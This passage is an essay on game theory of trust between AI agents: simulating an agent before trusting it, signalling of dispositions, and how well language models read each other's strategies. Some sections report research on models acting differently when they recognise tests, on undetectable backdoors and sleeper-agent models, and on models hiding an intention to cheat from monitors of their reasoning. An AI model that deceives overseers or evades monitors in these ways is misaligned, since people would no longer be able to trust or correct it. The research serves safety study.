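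Alice pays for the checks and bears the remaining risk. If simulating costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100, which leaves Alice with 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars and Bobble with 25 thousand. A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, but Alice still simulates five times in six, the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent. Above $20,000, Alice would lose money in this equilibrium, so it no longer exists and she walks away.

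Bobble would therefore gain nothing by cutting the price from $7,000 to $1,000, but would gain a lot by cutting it from $30,000 to $19,000. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make its robot easier to understand, or even subsidise the cost of simulating it.

The option to simulate doesn't guarantee trust. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, a test would reveal cooperation too rarely to be worth $7,000. She then walks away without checking, and this is also an equilibrium because Bobble has no reason to behave better.

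### When the option to simulate helps and when it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other can benefit both when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. The result assumes that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could first commit publicly to a move, and that ties between the simulator's best replies don't matter. Under these assumptions, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it.

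The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because it isn't enough there for only one player to predict the other. Alice's position is different because she profits by trusting an AI she knows will cooperate.

In other games, simulation makes both players worse off. Suppose two people could each gain 100 by starting a business, with one of them keeping the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The partner wouldn't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. But if the partner could easily simulate the account holder's choice of password, the partner would steal the money. The account holder foresees this and refuses to join, so both miss out on the gain of 100.

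Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In another of their examples, the potential simulator chooses a row and the other player chooses a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, and the row player answers with Down and gets 2. If the row player is certain to simulate, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player then gets only 1. Being predictable lets the column player make a commitment that it couldn't otherwise make.

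These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact move, including the outcome of any random choice. If Alice could learn only the probabilities, predictability would protect her less. She would trust any AI that defected less than 20% of the time, since she would still gain on average. If checking were free and she always did it, Bobble could set the defection rate just below 20% and keep almost all of the $50,000 profit.

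### Dispositions that show

Bobble cooperates because Alice may check. The economist Robert Frank asked how people who cooperate even when they would gain by cheating could survive among people who cheat. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he argued that emotions such as guilt make some people honest, and that honest people can find one another because these emotions show in signs that are hard to fake, such as a blush.

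The payoffs used here illustrate how his model works. Let *h* be the share of honest people in a population. If nobody can tell who is honest, an honest person gets 3*h* − 1 on average from a random encounter, and a cheat gets 3*h*. Cheats always get 1 more, so they take over. If everyone can tell, and checking doesn't reduce their payoffs, honest people deal only with one another and get 2, while cheats are left with other cheats and get 0.

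Frank was most interested in the case where looking for the signs takes effort. If that effort lowers the payoff by 0.3, an honest person who looks gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Looking is worthwhile when 1.7 is more than 3*h* − 1, which means the honest share *h* is below 0.9. Cheats spread when *h* is above 0.9, because nobody looks, and decline when it is below 0.9, because honest people look. The population therefore settles at about 90% honest. As in Alice's case, some cheating always remains, because without it nobody would have a reason to check.

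Frank's model provides the link that premise 4 needs, because in it people detect the disposition itself and not just a habit of cooperating. The model assumes that cheats can't easily copy the signs of that disposition. This assumption is reasonable for blushing but poor for an AI agent's friendly tone, which its principal can choose.

### Cooperating without looking

How an agent decides can also reveal its disposition. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has.

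They explain this with a repeated two-player game called the envelope game. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope stating the gain from defecting. This temptation is low with probability *p* and high otherwise. Player 1 chooses whether to look inside, then whether to cooperate or defect. Player 2 sees both choices and either ends the relationship or continues it. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

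In each round, player 1 gets *a* by cooperating, *c*ₗ by defecting when the temptation is low, and *c*ₕ by defecting when it is high. Player 2 gets *b* if player 1 cooperates and a negative amount *d* if player 1 defects. A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low is worse for player 2 than no partner, because *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0, where *p* is the probability that the temptation is low.

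Suppose first that player 2 leaves only if player 1 defects. Player 1 can then look and still cooperate every time, but this is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ.

If player 2 also leaves when player 1 looks, player 1 can cooperate without looking. For this to be an equilibrium, the relationship needs to be worth only as much as the average temptation:

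*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ.

For example, let *a* be 1 and *w* be 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5. Suppose the temptation is 2 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, which averages 2.8. A player who looks and finds a 10 does better to take it and lose the relationship. A player who never looks can only weigh the average of 2.8 against 5, and does better to keep cooperating. If *b* is 1 and *d* is −10, player 2 would lose 0.1 per round on average with a partner who gives in to high temptations, so they have good reason to avoid partners who look.

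A population can reach this equilibrium without anyone working out the strategy. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that started from random mixtures of strategies and gradually adopted the more successful ones. Some settled on cooperating without looking, and others on always defecting, which is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) adapts the idea to a single encounter, in which not looking indicates that high temptations won't sway the player.

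Not looking at the temptation makes an agent predictable in the rare, high-stakes cases where its ordinary record is least informative. But the counterparty must be able to see that the agent didn't look, which requires some transparency about how the agent decides. The agent's principal could provide this by showing that the program never receives information about the temptation.

Rigid rules may work in a similar way. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people win trust by contributing to a common cause, because this sacrifice suggests that they will also make one to return a favour. A contribution that helps nobody earns just as much trust, so observers learn that someone is willing to make sacrifices, which falls short of good will.

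### Experiments on uncalculating cooperation

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. In one, subjects could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long subjects spent considering the cost. In both, subjects were more likely to cooperate without calculating the cost when others could observe how they decided. Subjects who cooperated this way were trusted more and were also more trustworthy.

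Later evidence is less clear. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports a repeat of the cost-checking experiment with a planned 1,306 pairs of people. In each pair, player A had 10 pence and learned that a cheat had kept all the money a victim had entrusted to him. Player A could help the victim at a cost of between 0 and 10 pence, and could check the exact cost first. Player B then decided how much of another 10 pence to entrust to player A. The researchers tripled this amount, and player A chose how much to give back. In half of the pairs, player B could take into account whether player A had checked.

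Engeler and Raihani again found that people who helped without checking the cost were more trustworthy, but found mixed evidence that observers trusted them more. The pattern didn't extend to people who paid to punish the cheat. One explanation is that someone who hesitates to help is probably thinking of the cost, while someone who hesitates to punish may be worrying about the harm it would do.

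Another attempt at replication failed, according to *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports the project that included this attempt, which repeated 26 online experiments and confirmed 54% of them. The researchers tested only one finding from each paper and warn that the result may not apply to a paper's other findings. The theory of cooperating without looking is therefore better supported than the claim that people reliably notice and reward it.

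### How AI agents respond to a good record

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how far language models rely on a partner's record. Four agents play a series of escape games, and each holds one of four arithmetic puzzles. To escape, one of them must volunteer a password made up of all four answers. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see a puzzle and solve it on its own. A wrong password eliminates the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

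Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a script whose answers Chen controlled. For comparison, Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games in which the script answered correctly.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Change | Partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
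| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. When the partner gave one wrong answer in the first game and then ten right ones, GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more than they did with a flawless partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory. Sonnet's total checking didn't rise.

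The models also differed in which partners they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models spread theirs much as before. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed after two failures in a row at the start, but only 24% when the two failures came four games apart.

Models that checked less usually did better. GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in all six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest, and in the scenarios with failures, 99% of its eliminations happened because nobody volunteered. These results come from only five to ten series of games per condition and from one set of payoffs that heavily penalize indecision.

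The script had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and its answers didn't depend on whether anyone was checking. The experiment therefore shows that models act on premise 2 and extrapolate from a good record, but not that they can tell a well-disposed partner from one that is waiting to defect. A strategic partner could answer correctly until the checks had almost stopped, then defect.

### Like conditions

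The main objection to trusting a good record is that past behaviour predicts future behaviour only under similar conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

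In the laboratory, the cars were perfectly predictable, and repeating the test would have produced the same clean result every time. The official test could not detect the deviation caused by the software, but researchers revealed the cars' real emissions by putting measuring equipment on board and driving them on ordinary roads.

Running many tests can still be useful if the agent sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a cheat spots each test with probability *t*, independently of the others, and defects whenever it fails to spot one. It passes *n* tests with probability *t*ⁿ. If *t* is 0.9, only 12% of cheats pass 20 tests. If *t* is 0.99, 82% pass, and if *t* is 1, they all pass and the tests can't distinguish them from honest agents.

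Alice's sandbox has the same weakness. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Bobble's AI can't tell the simulation from the real interaction, or can't act on the difference, and warn that this may be hard to ensure as AI agents become more capable. An AI that could tell them apart would cooperate in the sandbox and then take Alice's savings, leaving her with a loss of $107,000 instead of $100,000.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were evaluations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing.

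In another study from 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning shows awareness of a test. They also trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training may have worked partly by making o3 better at spotting tests, so its rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

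A record can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. A counterparty that words its request in a new way may therefore get behaviour that no earlier encounter has tested.

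## Can real AI systems be read well enough for this to work?

The main weakness of judging an agent by its record is that the record doesn't cover situations that haven't come up yet. The agent's rule does cover them, but reading it helps only if the counterparty can work out what the rule will do. In a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, programs of any kind received each other's source code before playing. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Language models can now interpret code without proving theorems about it.

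### How well language models read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, built a test of this ability called SPARC. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which people wrote in Python for a public research library. The strategies average 76 lines, and the longest has 278. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the strategies.

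Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models saw the code in three versions, including a masked one and an obfuscated one. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless class names, since a name like TitForTat could reveal the answer. The obfuscated version replaces nearly every name with a random string.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
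|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

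Removing the names lowered the strongest models' scores by only a few points, so they must have been following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step had a much larger effect, nearly doubling Mistral Small's score on the original code.

The models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random numbers. The test may explain part of this gap. If the correct answer came from a single run, even a perfect reader would sometimes get it wrong, because a strategy that defects 5% of the time still cooperates in all ten rounds about 60% of the time.

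An accuracy of 88% is more than cooperation requires in the alarm model described earlier. If a reader errs equally often on cooperative and uncooperative programs, it catches 88% of defectors and raises a false alarm for 12% of cooperators. With the payoffs used here, cooperation at that false-alarm rate requires a detection rate of only 41%.

However, the people who wrote these strategies had no reason to mislead a reader, whereas a player who plans to defect will look for a program that readers tend to misjudge. SPARC also covers behavior against only one opponent. CooperateBot and a strategy that punishes every defection both get a "yes", but a counterparty deciding whether to defect needs to tell them apart.

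### Games between programs that language models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs that played each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, each copy described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. From the second match on, it could first study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. During a match, each program also received the opponent's current code.

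In the Prisoner's Dilemma matches, each player got 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. In the second game, the Coin Game, red and blue coins appear on a small grid. A player gains 1 by picking up any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving coins of the opponent's colour alone.

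Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including in how they wrote their code.

Every type generally scored best against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two types. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs and found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, while deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints often.

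In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this, it planned to include a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move" and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contains neither, and anyone who follows its main loop can see that it predicts the opponent's move. A counterparty could also guard against misleading names and comments by removing them before reading the code, which reduces a strong reader's accuracy only slightly.

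Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how far the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions, and found that this influence peaked in the first match and then fell sharply. The copies of Kimi K2 still reacted to each other, and after the first match the judge found only 9.9% of strategies unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The copies studied the opponent between matches and wrote programs that responded mainly to its moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

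The cooperation that emerged in these experiments' ten-round matches could have come from ordinary reciprocity. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a single encounter, where a program has no earlier moves to respond to and must rely on the code alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the score maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time. The labels "cooperative" and "deceptive" describe the agents' instructions, so a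 population of deceptive agents may still cooperate much of the time.

In another experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, an approach that might avoid CliqueBot's fragility. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, which could produce the same result without any useful comparison of code.

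Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they tested only two games with two players, and that real agents will rarely see each other's complete code. The models' training data probably also included well-known strategies.

### Transparent agents that learn

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) found mixed results on whether transparent learning agents reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as evidence that they do not. In the study, two agents repeatedly play a one-shot game and adjust their policies after each round. Each agent can predict how the other will respond to it, but at least one time in a thousand it must act without looking, which prevents an endless loop of predictions.

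Simple learners, which adjust as if the other agent's policy were fixed, always ended up defecting. Hutter also tested learners that account for how their own policy will change what the other agent learns. These reliably reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with policies similar to εGroundedFairBot.

They did worse in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each learner tried to get the other to give way, and sometimes neither gave way, which is the worst outcome for both. Transparency helped when both learners could gain from the same outcome, but not reliably when they wanted different ones.

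Hutter's agents only had to interpret simple policies. In a game with two moves, four numbers describe an agent's whole policy, and a formula gives the result of the mutual predictions. The study is evidence about the incentives of agents that can already read each other. It doesn't show whether large neural networks could read each other.

### Newer models as readers

More recent models still defect when no mechanism supports cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that all of them defected throughout. Contracts and trusted mediators raised cooperation more than repetition and reputation did. The study did not test access to the other agent's code.

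Glass used newer models to interpret strategies written in ordinary prose. In each encounter, only one player acts, choosing whether to share a sum of money or keep it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and makes that choice by applying the acting player's strategy to the other player's. Playing each of nine strategies against all nine, itself included, took 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78, although another Claude model had to make eight of Fable's decisions.

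The most successful strategy, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping the money. When two copies of Mirror meet, they face the same circularity as two FairBots, because the strategy's text is consistent with both players sharing and with both keeping the money. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBots, but here the model chose to share, and Glass attributes that choice to the model rather than the strategy.

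This works because a single model interprets both strategies. Two agents with separate interpreters might resolve the circularity differently. Glass's set-up also guarantees that the published text determines the decision, so no player can publish one strategy and follow another. With real agents, a counterparty would need evidence that the agent follows the strategy it published.

### Source code and weights

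The programs in these experiments are much easier to read than the models that write them. Every line of a Python program has a fixed meaning. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "defect after a defection".

Lin, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) why one neural network can't simply read another's weights. There are too many weights, they have no clear structure, and different sets of them can produce the same behaviour. For example, you can reorder a layer of ten units in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A CliqueBot that compared weights would treat reordered versions of itself as different programs.

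A deployed agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, tools and memory, and on the random sampling that selects its words. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's cooperative and deceptive agents had identical weights and differed only in their instructions, so a counterparty could not have told them apart by reading the weights alone. Sampling adds uncertainty even when everything else is known. An agent with a 95% chance of keeping an agreement at each of 20 independent decisions has only a 36% chance of keeping it throughout.

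One way around the problem is to have the model write a short program that acts in its place. Lin and colleagues developed a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a program in response to its opponent's code. The method succeeded in several coordination games and a grid foraging task. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) similarly uses a language model to write readable programs instead of training an opaque network, as the standard method does.

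This approach suits tasks that fit into a short program, such as choosing moves or setting prices by a formula. It is harder to use for negotiating in ordinary language, where the agent may need the full model to understand each message. If the program can consult the model during play, the counterparty again has to predict the model. The program also binds the agent only while it is in force, and Kimi K2 could write a new one after every match.

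### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, limits how certain a reader can be about what programs do. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behavior (as opposed to text), if some programs have that property and others lack it. Lin and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason why formal verification cannot handle arbitrary programs.

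Suppose someone did have a perfect test for whether a program cooperates with FairBot. They could take any program *M* and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run *M*.
2. When *M* has finished, cooperate.

The new program cooperates with FairBot if and only if *M* finishes. The test would therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

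The theorem rules out a test that always gives the right answer for every program. Readers still have several options:

- They can verify particular programs. Duclaux and colleagues did so when they used Lean to check how DupocBot and CupodBot behave.
- They can use a test that sometimes gives no answer and, like DupocBot, defect when it gives none.
- They can restrict the programming language, as Tennenholtz did by excluding loops.
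- They can ask what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and run it to find out.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try formal verification, so they leave open whether language models can write programs that pass it.

The main obstacle to reading a neural network is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A network takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word, so anyone with its weights can find out what it does with a given input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments each. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, and an agent's principal may know of an input that the testers will never try.

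### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can sometimes plant one that no practical inspection will find. Their proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

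Their first result applies to inspectors who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. The trainer can add a backdoor to any model by using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Inspectors without the key have practically no chance of producing one, so they see only normal behaviour.

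In the second result, inspectors can also see the model's architecture, weights and training data. This result applies to certain training methods that choose some of the model's numbers at random and fit the rest to the data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method with the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, so the finished model looks the same as one without a backdoor.

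Such a backdoor is a deviation that the counterparty cannot detect. A principal could publish the weights of an agent that cooperates until it receives a message containing the trigger, then send that message when defecting would benefit the principal. If both principals can hide defection in this way, publishing the weights does not help make cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second result applies only to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, that are trained by particular methods. It does not show that the same is possible for today's large language models, or that anyone has done it. The attack also requires the trainer to control the random numbers used in training. Drawing them from a public source would block the attack, but the counterparty would then need proof that the training had used those numbers.

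In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Suppose the correct answers follow a simple linear rule and a user wants the answer for an input *x* that may contain a trigger. The user picks a random input *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This gives the correct answer for *x*, and neither question is likely to contain the trigger. But the method works only when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, and whether an agent will keep an agreement doesn't follow such a formula.

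The 2022 result may also not apply to backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning a model's training data, as the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) indicates.

### Interpretability and written reasoning

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They later found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of such models to predict almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. They cautioned that they had built these backdoors themselves, and that naturally arising deception might look different inside the model.

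Access to a model's internals can also help people find a problem they don't know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This result supports openness, but the training data helped as well as the weights, and companies rarely publish either for their leading models.

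These methods don't come close to fully describing a model's rule. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps a model took to produce particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace explains only one answer to one prompt, while a counterparty needs to know how the agent will behave in a situation that hasn't occurred yet.

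Written reasoning is easier to read. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may reveal a plan to defect. But a model doesn't have to follow this text the way a computer follows a program. When the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied added 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one internal path and calculated the last digit along another. When it was asked how it had done this, its explanation gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

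Another Anthropic team measured how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Using a hint is different from planning to defect, but if plans to defect appeared at the same rates, Claude would fall short of the one-third detection rate that cooperation needs here, and R1 would meet it only if false alarms were rare. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

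Training can make written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model could often tell when a model was cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When they trained the model to avoid reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. Later that year, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, jointly described monitoring written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. They recommended that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and consider how training choices affect this.

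A counterparty would also need to see the reasoning, which many companies hide, and judge it well. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. But if an agent judged similarity from its partner's written reasoning and rated nearly every partner as similar, defectors could exploit the agent, because its ratings would not distinguish them from cooperators.

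## When does being readable do harm?

Even if counterparties could read an agent perfectly, its principal might have honest reasons to stop them.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

An agent that cooperates with everyone has the most to lose from being read. Suppose two-thirds of the programs in a population are CooperateBots and the rest are DupocBots. As in the earlier equilibrium with this mix, a counterparty that can't tell them apart averages 2 whether it cooperates or defects. With slightly more DupocBots, it does better by cooperating, so each CooperateBot gets 2. But a counterparty that can read the programs will defect against only the CooperateBots. It averages 8/3 in the original mix, and each CooperateBot gets −1 instead of 2.

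The standard remedy is to cooperate conditionally, as DupocBot does, so that reading the agent's code doesn't help an exploiter. But this works only if the agent can read its counterparties' code. If they keep it closed, the agent has nothing to base its decision on.

Reading is risky for a language model because the text can manipulate it. A commenter on Glass's tournament predicted that an entry that did this would win, whatever the other player's strategy. The tournament has a manual review that rejects clear attempts, but two agents meeting on the open internet may have no such review.

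### Games that reward unpredictability

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins a penny from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins a penny from Alice if they differ.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Alice uses a deterministic program and Bob can read it. Bob works out which side of the coin it will show, shows the other, and wins every time. More complicated code doesn't help Alice as long as Bob can run it.

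Alice can protect herself by randomising. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) gives the calculation. If Alice shows heads with probability *p*, Bob averages 1 − 2*p* by showing heads and 2*p* − 1 by showing tails. One of these is positive unless *p* is exactly 1/2, when both are 0. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if Alice has too little randomness, Bob can win an amount proportional to the shortfall. If she needs 100 fair coin tosses for 100 rounds but has only 90 tosses' worth of randomness, Bob has a strategy that wins at least 0.1 pennies per round on average.

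Alice can safely publish a program that tosses a fair coin, provided that Bob can't see or predict the toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks each move with probability 1/3, an opponent who reads its code learns only those odds, which are useless to them. But if the robot's owner draws a move at random and then submits a robot that always plays it, the opponent learns the move. So the draw must happen after the opponent has read the code, and must come from a source that the code doesn't reveal.

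Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that publishing the odds costs nothing in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The best odds to announce are the same as the best odds to keep secret. In other games, announcing them can be an advantage. In his example, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
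| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without any commitment, player 1 always prefers Up, so player 2 answers with Left and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 publicly commits to Down, player 2 answers with Right and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 instead commits to choosing at random, with Down just over half the time, Right is still player 2's best answer and player 1 averages almost 2.5. But if player 2 could see the result of the random draw before answering, player 2 would answer Up with Left, and player 1 could never average more than 2.

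Airport security uses the same idea. *Deployed ARMOR protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) notes that attackers can watch patrols and exploit any pattern. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software that began randomising road checkpoints and canine patrols there in August 2007. The software solves a game in which the attacker already knows the odds of each schedule, so it doesn't rely on keeping those odds secret.

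### What private randomness costs

An agent that randomises privately can also cheat some of the time, as Bobble's AI could if Alice learned only its odds of defecting. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that learning the odds never helps in games where the simulated agent sees the other player's move before acting.

Giving Alice the option of trusting an investment robot only partly can help if the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. In the paper's example, with payoffs in thousands of dollars, full trust brings Alice 20 if the robot cooperates and −100 if it defects. Partial trust brings her 10 or −25. If the robot cooperates with probability *q*, full trust is worth 120*q* − 100 and partial trust 35*q* − 25, so she prefers full trust only when *q* is above about 88%. The robot's owner earns more from full trust, and so has a reason to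 keep *q* above that level.

Private randomness can also make cooperation possible. The two partners in the earlier password example could safely go into business if a simulation revealed only that the password was random.

### Credible threats

Readable commitments make threats as believable as promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs for the game of chicken, in which a driver who doesn't swerve "dares":

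| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If player 1 is bound to a program that always dares, and player 2 reads it before choosing, player 2 does best by swerving. Player 2 then gets 1 and player 1 gets 5. A player whose published code yields to such programs is an easy target, because anyone can see that the threat will work.

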